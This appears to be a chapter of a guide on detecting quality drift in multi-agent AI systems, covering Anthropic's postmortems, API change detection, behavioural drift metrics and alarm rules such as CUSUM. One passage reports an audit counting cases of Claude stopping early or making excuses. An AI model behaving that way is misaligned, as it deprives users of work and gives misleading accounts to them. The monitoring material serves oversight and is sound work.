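### Three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic, 2025

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of quality losses that its own tests at first missed. They cover its Claude models and products built on agents rather than multi-agent systems, but they show how performance drift looked to a company with far more means to measure it than most operators have.

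Anthropic traces the degraded answers of August and early September 2025 to three bugs in the infrastructure that serves its models. One was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a context window of a million tokens. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised that share, which peaked at 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of the Claude Code users who sent requests in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages were likely to go to the same wrong server, so some users fared much worse than the average. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and completed the rollout on the last cloud platform on 18 September.

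On 25 August, engineers deployed a faulty configuration to servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally caused the model to give a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September.

A workaround added in December 2024 had been hiding the remaining bug. To produce a token, the server samples from the most probable candidates. Anthropic added the workaround after noticing that its TPU software sometimes dropped the single most probable token when the temperature was zero. This happened because different steps of the calculation ran at different numerical precision and so identified different tokens as the most probable. In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th),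 engineers deployed code that fixed the precision problem, and removed the workaround. This exposed a fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The fault depended on unrelated circumstances, such as which operations had run before, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic rolled the code back on Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September after confirming the effect there, and on Opus 3 on 12 September after user reports that fitted the bug. It also rolled the code back on Sonnet 4, although it could never reproduce the fault there.

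Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems users reported, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Users' complaints conflicted because each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Judging by the sample-size formula, the misrouting was probably hard to detect in the first weeks. Even if every misrouted request had failed, a success rate of 90% would have dropped only to 89.3%, and an unpaired test needs about 28,000 tasks per period to detect that drop. Measuring success rates separately for each type of server would have exposed the problem with far fewer tasks. Among other measures, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations that run continuously on the production systems.

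### Three harness changes in Claude Code, 2026

Anthropic's second postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), covers March and April 2026. The API was unaffected this time. Anthropic had made three changes to Claude Code's harness, and these changes also affected two related products.

| In effect | Change | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium, to shorten long waits | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
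| 26 March to 10 April | Deletion of old reasoning when a user resumes a session after more than an hour | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn |
| 16 to 20 April | A system prompt instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in final answers | Coding quality fell |

Before making the first change, Anthropic had found in tests that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits. It considered the tradeoff worthwhile until users objected.

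The deletion bug is the most instructive for people who run agents. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so the context at each step includes the reasons for earlier edits and tool calls. Providers also cache this history, which makes follow-up requests cheaper. Anthropic wanted to save tokens by deleting old reasoning once after an hour's pause, when the cache had expired. Instead, the bug deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every later request. The agent kept working with less and less of a record of why it had acted, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The deletions also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early.

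Code reviews, automated tests and employees' own use of the product all missed the bug, which appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One involved message queues on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

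Anthropic tested the word limits internally for several weeks and found no regression. During the investigation, it removed individual lines of the system prompt to measure the effect of each, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks that evaluation contained, so outsiders can't judge how precise the 3% is. If the success rate was near 90% and the drop was three percentage points, an unpaired comparison on a few hundred tasks would probably have missed it.

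Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not reproduce the problems, either in its evaluations or through its employees' use of the product. It has since promised to have more employees use the exact public build and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt.

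InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* describes an audit by a user, Stella Laurenzo, of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude Code had shifted from researching first towards editing first, though the postmortem does not confirm all her claims. InfoQ also quotes a Reddit user who noted that people notice poor answers in a conversation, while in an automated pipeline the damage may surface only three tasks later. The same could happen in the invoice system, where nobody reads the document reader's output before the policy checker uses it.

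### Testing whether the provider changed the model

When a system's success rate falls, its operator will want to know whether the model behind the API changed. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether the same numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked to. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. As *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* points out, the study compared versions that were openly labeled as different, though it is often the first reference cited for silent changes.

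Later work tests whether an API's outputs have changed, regardless of the effect on quality. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares answers from an API with answers from a trusted copy of the model, using a statistic that is large when answers resemble others from the same source more than those from the other source. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 endpoints (addresses where providers serve a model) for Meta's Llama models differed from the weights Meta had released. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also compares an API with a local reference model. A company that rents a closed model and has no trusted copy cannot make either comparison, but it can compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones.

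*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a very cheap way to detect changes in the model behind an API. The method sends the letter "x" and requests one token of output, along with the probabilities the model assigned to the leading candidates. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing changes, so the method averages them over many requests from two periods. It then randomly shuffles the requests between the periods to see how often chance alone produces as large a difference. Hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more than four months revealed 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Two providers declined to give details when asked and two did not answer, so most of the 37 remain unconfirmed. The method requires an API that returns probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter did.

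None of the 37 suspected changes was at OpenAI, but Ristea and Mavroudis saw OpenAI's configuration codes vary constantly in 2026. This suggests that many configuration changes have little effect on the output, although the periods and models differ and the threshold for a suspected change was high.

The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) needs only the output text. It searches for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more first tokens tie as the most probable. At temperature zero, an ordinary prompt returns the same first token every time, usually even after a small change in the weights. At a tie, the output varies between the tied tokens, and even a tiny change can make the model return only one of them. The method sends random prompts three times each, keeps five whose answers vary, and samples each of these 50 times as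 a reference. Every later check sends each prompt three times. With two tied tokens, three requests to an unchanged model all return the same token a quarter of the time (2 × ½³), so a single prompt would be unreliable.

Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes that persisted for at least four days. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint a year.

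At that price, such a check is worth running, and an alert is a good reason to rerun the fixed test set. But it would have been little help in either of Anthropic's cases. The 2026 changes were made in the harness and did not change the API. In early August 2025, when 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, a check of 15 requests would have had about an 11% chance of reaching one of those servers.

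### Counting kinds of failure

A success rate doesn't show why tasks fail. The best-known classification of failures in multi-agent systems is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It has 14 failure modes in three categories: faults in the specification, misalignment between agents, and faults in verification. The paper derives these modes from a close analysis of 150 traces and applies them to more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks. Human annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). An LLM judge had a kappa of 0.77 with the experts.

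Even if such a judge labels every failed invoice, the weekly counts for the 14 failure modes are too small to plot usefully. At 200 graded tasks a week and 90% success, there are 20 failures to divide among the modes. If ten modes average two cases each, any one of them will reach five or more in about 5% of weeks by chance, and at least one of the ten will do so in about 40% of weeks.

The labels are also less stable than the kappa suggests. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several LLM judges identical inputs and definitions, but they still disagreed about the causes of failures. For example, the company paid the corrected invoice twice because the harness dropped the document reader's note. One judge might label this "ignored agent input" because the policy checker did not act on the note, while another might choose "incorrect verification" because the checker approved the invoice. Neither label would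 lead an engineer to the harness, because both describe the symptom.

Changes in the system's design can also shift the counts. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST to over 1,600 failed runs and warns that failure profiles depend on how much agents communicate, because several modes can occur only if they do. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), three of the modes, including loss of conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. An operator who merges the router with the document reader should therefore restart the counts.

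*Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) argues that MAST cannot map live signals to its categories and so always lags behind the failure. This makes MAST unsuitable as an alarm, but an operator can still use it for a quarterly review if they keep the judge fixed and check it against human labels. A thirteen-week quarter yields about 260 failures, or about 87 in each of the three categories if they are equally common. A category would then have to grow by about a third from one quarter to the next for the increase to be distinguishable from chance.

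## Measuring changes in how the agents behave

Grading invoices is slow, and a weekly sample of 200 is too small to reveal a small decline quickly. Behavioural measures don't require known correct answers, so an operator can compute them from the trace of every invoice. They compare current behaviour with a baseline period, covering which tools the agents call and in what order, how they word their messages and how they pass on work. A large difference means something has changed, but the change may be harmless or even an improvement.

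### Which tools the agents call

Suppose the payments agent also has two tools that don't appear in the trace, a currency converter and a lookup for suppliers' bank details. The table shows invented figures for the agent's tool calls in a baseline month with 450 invoices and in two possible later months. In the first later month, the company has opened its Polish branch, and many of the 400 invoices are in złoty. In the second, the agent pays 20 of the 450 invoices twice.

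| Tool | Baseline | Polish branch | Double payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule transfer | 450 | 400 | 470 |
| Add ledger line | 450 | 400 | 450 |
| Convert currency | 80 | 180 | 80 |
| Look up bank details | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,020 |

Lenders use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether this year's applicants resemble last year's. If pᵢ is the share of calls that went to tool i in the baseline and qᵢ is its share now, then

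PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

For the Polish branch, transfers and ledger lines each fall from 45% to 40% of calls, and each contributes about 0.006. Currency conversion rises from 8% to 18% and contributes 0.081, for a total of 0.093. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable and those above 0.25 as a large shift. The new branch is harmless but nearly reaches the 0.1 threshold.

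The double payments produce a PSI of only 0.0005, which is less than chance alone would produce. If calls were independent, two samples of 1,000 calls from an unchanged agent would have a PSI of about (4 − 1) × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or 0.006. PSI misses the fault because 20 extra transfers barely change the mix of tools. Counting transfers per invoice would reveal it, since that figure should be exactly 1.00 and has risen to 1.04.

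PSI also handles new tools poorly. If a tool receives no calls in one period, the formula has no finite value, so analysts replace the zero with a small share, and the result depends on the share they choose. A new tool with 1% of the calls adds 0.05 to the PSI if the substitute is 0.01%, and 0.09 if it is 0.0001%.

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids this problem by comparing both periods with their average, mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2:

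JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ · log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ · log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

Each sum is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. JSD ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no tool in common. The JSD for the Polish branch is 0.016.

These measures can reveal shifts that permission checks miss. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) simulates 300 steps of an agent with six tools, ranging from a safe read to a risky delegation. The agent's calls are 75% safe, 20% borderline and 5% risky at first, and then the mix shifts. Every call is permitted, so a rule against forbidden calls never triggers. The paper proves that under such a rule the divergence can take any value up to the full difference between the early and late periods.

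An operator also needs to know how much the measure moves when nothing has changed. *AgentMark* (2026), a paper on watermarking agents' behaviour, compared the probabilities that agents gave to their possible actions in repeated runs of the same tasks. At the first step, the JSD between runs was 0.07 on one benchmark and 0.08 on another. Over whole runs it averaged higher, at 0.18 and 0.46, because small early differences made the runs diverge. These figures compare individual decisions, so an operator can't use them to judge a monthly total such as 0.016 and has to measure the noise in the monthly totals themselves.

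Commercial agents show similar variation between runs. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) ran one unchanged configuration of a financial research agent seven times on 18 questions. The agent met between 105 and 123 of 149 criteria in each run. It read an Amazon filing for the wrong fiscal period in six runs, and made the same mistake for three other companies in some runs.

### Order, wording and handoffs

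Tool shares don't reflect the order of calls. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer sequence gives a normalized distance with a maximum of 1. The payments agent normally schedules the transfer and then adds the ledger line. If it schedules the transfer twice before adding the ledger line, the distance from the normal sequence is 1, or 0.33 when normalized. If it adds the ledger line first, the distance is 2, or 1.00 when normalized. Reversing the calls is harmless if both succeed, but its normalized distance is three times that of paying a supplier twice.

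For the wording of messages, the operator can use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual distance between two embeddings u and v is

1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

This distance rises when someone tells the agents to keep messages short, or when the agents start quoting invoices in Polish. It typically rises very little when one digit of an account number changes, even though that digit determines who receives the money.

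The alarm threshold matters as much as the distance. *Recursive Governance* (2026) simulates drift as a rotation of such vectors. Correcting how the paper estimates normal variation lowered the threshold for one tier of agents from 0.126 to 0.052. This moved one agent with deliberately injected drift from a mild warning to a severe one, although its behavior hadn't changed. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-agent Systems* (2025) instead represents each agent as a point in a shared space and provides statistical tests of whether an agent or a whole group has moved. The method doesn't require access to the agents' internals, so it suits a company that rents its models.

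Other measures describe interactions between agents. The number of messages per completed handoff rises when agents misunderstand each other, but also when blurred photographs lead the policy checker to ask reasonable questions. The agreement rate, such as the share of invoices on which the policy checker accepts the document reader's fields, falls when suppliers send worse documents. A rise in this rate can also indicate a problem, because the policy checker may be accepting every field without checking it.

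Role adherence measures whether each agent keeps to its own kind of task. The usual formula is the mutual information between agents a and task types t:

I = Σ p(a, t) · log₂[ p(a, t) / (p(a) · p(t)) ]

If four agents each do only their own task and all tasks are equally common, I is 2 bits. Suppose poor photographs then return to the document reader so often that extraction makes up 70% of all tasks and the other three types 10% each. Every agent still does only its own task, but I falls to 1.36 bits. Dividing I by the entropy of the task mix, which is 2 bits in the first month and 1.36 bits in the second, corrects the error and gives 1 in both months.

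### The Agent Stability Index

Rath combines twelve measures of this kind into the Agent Stability Index, or ASI:

ASI = 0.30·C + 0.25·T + 0.25·I + 0.20·B

Each letter is the average of three components, scaled so that 1 means perfect stability.

| Group | Components |
|---|---|
| C: response consistency | Embedding similarity of outputs for equivalent inputs; edit distance between chains of reasoning; JSD between predicted and actual accuracy |
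| T: tool use | Chi-squared statistic for tool frequencies; edit distance between tool sequences; KL divergence of tool parameters |
| I: coordination | Share of decisions with unanimous or large-majority agreement; messages per successful handoff; mutual information between agents and task types |
| B: behavioural boundaries | Variation in output length; new clusters of errors; share of interactions that need human correction |

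The first 20 interactions of a workflow are the baseline. Rath computes the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and detects drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

The weights create a blind spot. If all three coordination components fall to zero and the other nine stay at one, the index is

0.30 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.75

which is not below 0.75, so no alarm sounds however long this lasts. The same happens if all three tool-use components fall to zero. In practice noise would keep the other components below one, which makes the index more sensitive. Rath's simulated systems start at about 0.94. If the other groups stay at that level, the alarm sounds once coordination falls below 0.18.

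A single component affects the index even less. Human correction has a weight of 0.20 / 3, or about 0.067, so the index would be 0.93 if clerks had to correct every payment while all other components stayed at one.

The paper doesn't explain how it converts the components to a scale from 0 to 1, although some of the raw measures have no upper limit. A KL divergence of 1 becomes 0.50 under the formula 1/(1 + x), 0.37 under e⁻ˣ, and 0 on a linear scale that ends at 1. The chi-squared statistic also grows with the number of calls, even if the size of the shift stays the same. Two companies could therefore compute different indices from the same traces, and a threshold of 0.75 would mean something different for each.

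Some inputs will also be missing. The accuracy component requires known correct answers, so the full index requires labeled data. The reasoning component requires the model's written reasoning, which a provider can hide from customers at any time.

Rath also uses three different thresholds. The alarm threshold is 0.75, but "detectable drift" begins below 0.85, and in the performance comparison a system counts as drifted below 0.70. Rath's most striking figure, that drift appears after a median of 73 interactions, uses the 0.85 threshold. In the simulation, the index at first falls by 0.08 per 50 interactions, so it would take about 60 more interactions to fall from 0.85 to 0.75. The drop must then appear in three windows before the alarm goes off. If the windows don't overlap, the median workflow, at 127 interactions, ends before the third window is full.

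In Rath's 847 simulated workflows, stable systems (index above 0.85) completed 87.3% of their tasks, with 0.31 human interventions per task. Drifted systems (index below 0.70) completed 50.6%, with 0.98 interventions per task. Simulation parameters also determined what counted as correct, so the link between the index and success depends on how Rath built the simulation. The paper's small p-values cannot show that the link exists elsewhere. The link is also partly circular. The index includes human intervention, so the drifted group tends to have more interventions by construction. The same applies to accuracy, though each component carries only a small part of the total weight.

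The paper's limitations section nevertheless describes the data as coming from "enterprise applications in financial services" and mentions observation windows of up to 18 months. The methods section describes only simulated workflows, with "equivalent timeframes" of 3 to 18 months. Unless Rath publishes real logs, readers should treat the results as outputs of a simulation. The twelve components are still reasonable things to record, but an operator would learn more by plotting them separately than by adding them up.

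### Structural drift in communication loops

The measures above describe the messages and calls themselves. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) studies the relation between one message and the next. It defines structural drift as a change in two quantities, closure or contribution, or in how these differ between the two sides of an exchange.

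Closure holds if a stage receives the message the pipeline returned, after any transformation the operator has declared. In the invoice system, the operator has declared that the harness passes on only five of the document reader's fields. If a bug also dropped the due date, closure would fail. Closure would still hold when the harness drops the note "replaces invoice 097", because the note isn't in those five fields, but the company would pay the corrected invoice twice.

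Contribution measures how much a message affects the reply. Let S be the message a stage has received, A the message it sends in response and S′ the next message it receives. With H as entropy, the average uncertainty in bits, the contribution of A is

ε = 1 − H(S′ | S, A) / H(S′ | S)

Suppose the policy checker and the document reader discuss a blurred photograph. If we know only the reader's previous message, its next one is equally likely to concern the amount or the date, so the uncertainty, H(S′ | S), is 1 bit. If we also know the checker's question, one topic has a probability of 90%, and the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits. The question's contribution is the share of the uncertainty it removes, here 0.53. The contribution would fall to zero if the reader began to ignore the questions, but it can also change for harmless reasons. If the exchanges become so routine that the reader's previous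 message already makes its reply certain, H(S′ | S) is zero and the contribution is undefined.

Hafez and colleagues computed both quantities for 58 conversations between a person and a model, eight exchanges between two models, and 2,171 games between pairs of people. They then replaced each message A with one from another turn while keeping S and S′. In ten sets of results from conversations that included a model, this cut the contribution by a median of 87% to 92%, depending on how they chose the replacement. The measure thus depends on which message came before the reply, not only on length or general topic.

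The results don't show that it can detect faults, because the logs contain each message only once. The message sent and the message received are therefore always identical, so closure holds by construction. Testing fault detection would require separate records of what left one stage and what arrived at the next. All 58 conversations with a model involved the same person, and only 24 were clear enough to measure contribution on both sides.

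The method also needs long records. In simulated records with an effect of fixed size, it found the effect 24% of the time with 40 transitions and 84% of the time with 250. Agents exchange only a few messages per invoice, so an operator would have to pool records from many invoices. Hafez and colleagues had no labelled faults to test against, and they report no false-alarm rate or detection delay. They name detection on live systems as the next step.

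### Evidence from real logs

Of the work covered here, Stella Laurenzo's audit of Claude Code sessions comes closest to testing tool-use measures on logs from real work. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* identifies Laurenzo as an AI director at the chipmaker AMD. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a fuller text posted by benvanik (2026), gives the figures by period and week.

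| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|
| File reads, share of tool calls | 46.5% | 31.0% |
| Edits, share of tool calls | 7.1% | 15.4% |
| Reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |

With all other calls as a third category, the PSI between the two periods is 0.14. By the rule of thumb, this is a moderate shift, although the user had found Claude Code unusable for complex work. The last row is more informative than the PSI because it measures a specific kind of carelessness. For the invoice system, a similar measure would be the share of transfers that the payments agent schedules without a matching purchase order.

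The cause is harder to establish. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March, but this cannot explain the whole shift, because reads per edit had already fallen from 21.8 in the last days of January to 6.3 in the first week of February and 2.8 by mid-February. The largest weekly drop was therefore within the audit's baseline period.

bcherny, who works on Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News that a new default from 9 February had let the model decide for itself how long to reason. The work also changed. The user went from one to three sessions at a time in February to between five and ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. Any of these changes could have altered the mix of tools.

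The audit's other evidence has similar problems. It links the decline to the disappearance of the model's reasoning from the logs, but bcherny says this affected only what users saw. The audit also counts 173 cases in which a script detected Claude stopping early or making excuses, all after 8 March. The script searches for phrases that were each added after a specific incident, so its list fits the period of decline better than the period before it. Finally, Claude wrote the report on its own logs.

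Other evidence from deployed systems is less informative about label-free measures. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) followed an agent that conducts job interviews for the recruiting firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, people rated 2,611 of its interviews. Its reliability changed noticeably even between logged updates, which is good evidence that unrecorded changes matter in practice. The rating rubric includes latency, interruptions and pace of speech, which software could measure without a human rater. Comparing such measurements with the ratings would be a useful test, but Zhang and Esposito don't do this.

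*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a recommendation system whose content became repetitive while its accuracy scores stayed within range. Discovering this took one to two weeks and a deliberate audit of output entropy and the number of different creators per session. This suggests that measuring variety can detect repetition that accuracy scores don't show. But Pandey publishes no data from that system and validates the proposed framework on public benchmarks. Neither study computes Rath's index.

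### Whether drift accumulates

One equation covers the main possibilities. Let D be a system's distance from its baseline after t steps:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b·Dₜ + noise

If b is positive, drift speeds up as it grows. If a and b are both zero, the distance wanders without settling. If b is between −2 and 0, the distance settles around −a/b.

Drift speeds up in Rath's simulation, with the index falling more than twice as fast between interactions 300 and 400 as in the first 100. Rath attributes this partly to feedback through shared memory and conversation history. The strength of that feedback in real systems remains unknown.

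Zhang and Esposito assume that, apart from repairs, reliability changes with no overall tendency to rise or fall. They estimate that after about five weeks, the uncertainty in a forecast is as large as the biggest change they saw from an update. They call this estimate imprecise because most of the change in reliability came in a few sudden steps. Over the whole period, reliability rose by 0.53 standard deviations. So reliability doesn't have to decline in a system that engineers keep repairing, but we can't tell from this result what would have happened without the repairs.

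The main evidence that drift levels off comes from Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*. They measured the KL divergence between the next-word probabilities of three open-weight models and those of GPT-4.1, used as the reference for behaviour that stays on goal. In one task, the models had to rewrite a passage as three formal bullet points while instructions to be informal grew stronger with each of eight turns. In the other, the models played customers of a shop or an airline. The divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing. Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 of the customer task lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised an LLM judge's scores by 16% to 27%.

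The paper is fairly good evidence that long conversations need not degrade steadily, but weaker evidence for a force that pulls the models back. Dongre and colleagues fit the equation above and find negative values of b for every model. But b is also about −1 when each turn varies independently around a fixed level, and several estimates are close to that. An eight-turn conversation gives only seven changes to fit, and in a series that short, even a random walk tends to produce a negative estimate. For the smallest Llama model with reminders, b is −2.4, and the equation then predicts ever wider swings, which contradicts the claim that drift settles.

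Eight to ten turns is also short compared with an agent that works for hours, and the models were playing customers, not doing the agent's work. Dongre and colleagues cite studies that did find degradation, including work by Laban and others in which outputs gradually departed from the earlier context. The Claude Code bug that deleted old reasoning at every turn made long sessions worse too, but the cause was a fault in the harness, not the length of the sessions.

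In the invoice system, each invoice starts with a fresh context, so each conversation is short and has little time to drift. Drift that builds up over months must be stored somewhere, most likely in long-term memory. The operator can test this by running a copy of the system with the same model, prompts and tools, but with its memory restored to the state at launch. The live system and the copy each process the same invoices several times. If their behavior differs by more than their normal variation, the accumulated memory is the cause. If both have moved away from the original baseline by the same amount, the operator should look for a change in the model, the tools or the rest of the harness.

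## Deciding when a measured change is real

All these metrics fluctuate even when nothing is wrong. To separate real changes from chance, the operator needs an alarm rule that specifies how far a metric must move, or for how long, before someone investigates. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an alarm as the first time at which a statistic computed from the data so far exceeds a limit b. Lowering b shortens the detection delay, the time from the start of a fault until the operator learns of it, but causes more false alarms.

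### Control charts and the daily alarm load

A control chart plots a metric over time with limits that trigger an alarm when crossed. The usual limits are

μ ± kσ

where μ is the mean of the baseline readings and σ their standard deviation. Suppose the policy checker writes an average of 220 tokens per invoice, and the hourly averages have a standard deviation of 10. With k = 3, the alarm goes off below 190 and above 250. If the readings follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of them, or one in 370, fall outside these "three-sigma" limits by chance.

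One false alarm in 370 hours is tolerable, but the company has more than one chart. With four agents, twelve metrics and hourly checks, there are

4 × 12 × 24 = 1,152

checks a day, and 0.27% of these is about three false alarms daily. If the metrics are independent, only about 4% of days pass without one. If they are correlated, the average is still three, but the alarms come in bursts, because one busy hour at the model provider slows down all four agents.

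In practice the number is often higher. Waiting times tend to have a long tail, and if a metric follows an exponential distribution, 1.8% of readings exceed the upper limit, almost seven times as many as under a normal distribution. An average over 25 invoices at night also varies four times as much as an average over 400 in the daytime, so about 45% of night readings would cross limits set for the day. The operator therefore has to adjust the limits to the number of invoices in each hour.

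A short baseline also adds false alarms, because the operator has to estimate μ and σ from it. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, derive the false-alarm rate for limits based on the last w readings:

P( |T| > k · √(w / (w + 1)) )

where T follows Student's t-distribution with w − 1 degrees of freedom. For k = 3 the rate is 0.31% with 200 readings and 0.86% with 20. At 1,152 checks a day, the shorter baseline produces about ten false alarms instead of three or four.

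Fixed alarm thresholds can be worse still, because their false alarm rate depends on the sample size. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring by drawing daily batches from a dataset that never changed. With a threshold of 0.2, the population stability index (PSI) triggered a false alarm on all 30 days when a batch had 50 records, on about 12 days with 150 records, and on 1.6 days with 200. For a feature with ten bins, chance alone produces a PSI of about (10 − 1) / 50, or 0.18, with 50 records, and about 0.045 with 200.

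The simplest remedy is to widen the limits. At k = 4.2, the 48 charts produce about one false alarm a month. But if a metric shifts by one standard deviation, its chart takes two months on average to trigger.

### Adding up small deviations with CUSUM

A control chart tests each reading separately from the previous ones, so it detects small shifts slowly. In a worked example on JMP Community, a forum for users of the statistics software JMP, a chart with three-sigma limits takes about 119 readings to trigger an alarm after a shift of 0.6 standard deviations, which is about five days of hourly readings.

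CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the deviations instead. If zₜ is a reading's distance from the baseline mean in standard deviations, then

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − a), with S₀ = 0

and the alarm goes off when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h. The allowance a is usually half the shift that the operator wants to detect. This sum detects increases, and a second one with the sign of z reversed detects decreases.

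Suppose a prompt edit raises the policy checker's average from 220 to 230 tokens, a shift of one standard deviation. Most readings stay well below the limit of 250. With a = 0.5, the sum grows by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 an hour on average, so it reaches h = 5 after about ten hours. Without the edit, it would lose 0.5 an hour on average and keep returning to zero. SigmaXL, another statistics package, gives the exact averages for these settings as 10.4 readings to detect the shift and 465 readings between false alarms. The three-sigma chart takes longer to detect the shift, at 44 readings, and has more frequent false alarms, with 370 readings between them. It detects large, sudden changes faster. A shift of four standard deviations usually triggers it on the first reading, while CUSUM usually needs two.

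CUSUM's main advantage appears when the operator wants few false alarms. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), which applies the one-sided sum to networks of agents, states that the detection delay grows at most linearly with the threshold. The time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially, so a higher threshold costs little. For the 48 hourly charts, with independent and normal readings, the figures are:

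| Alarm rule | False alarms, all charts | Average delay for a shift of 1σ |
|---|---|---|
| Control chart, k = 3 | 3.1 a day | 44 hours |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 2.5 a day | 10 hours |
| Control chart, k = 4.2 | About 1 a month | 2 months |
| CUSUM, h = 9.3 | About 1 a month | 19 hours |

The gap between CUSUM and the control chart is smaller when a metric moves gradually. *GeomHerd* (2026) includes a small test on artificial data in which the mean rises linearly. With both rules set to give a false alarm in about 10% of unchanged series, CUSUM took a median of 28 steps to detect the rise, and the control chart took 49.

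These rules need so little compute that they can run on every trace. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUM alarms this way and reserves an LLM judge for suspicious cases, because each judgement requires a model call.

### Why repeated looks break an ordinary test

Many operators would instead run a significance test each week and investigate when the p-value is below 5%. That threshold gives a 5% false-alarm rate only for a single planned test. Suppose the operator tests after every batch of invoices, each time using all the data so far, and stops at the first significant result. If nothing has changed, the probability of a false alarm is about 14% after five tests and 25% after twenty, and it approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.

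One way to limit false alarms from repeated testing is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 52 weekly tests, each p-value would have to be below about 0.1%. The operator has to fix the number of tests in advance, but an agent system has no planned end date. Singh writes that the correction greatly reduces false alarms, but the paper's tables list the same numbers with and without it, so the experiment doesn't support this claim.

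A sequential test limits the probability of a false alarm over the whole life of the monitor. The operator could, for example, allow the test in week t a false-alarm probability of

5% / (t(t + 1))

which is 2.5% in the first week, 0.83% in the second and 0.42% in the third. These probabilities never add up to more than 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. But by week 52 only 0.002% is left, so a change would have to be very large to trigger an alarm.

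Modern sequential tests use the data more efficiently. One way to understand them is as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose the invoice system's success rate was 90% at launch and the operator worries about a fall to 80%. The operator starts with €1 of imaginary money. Each failed invoice multiplies it by 0.20 / 0.10 = 2, and each success multiplies it by 0.80 / 0.90 ≈ 0.89. If the rate is still 90%, the bets are fair, since

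0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 0.89 ≈ 1

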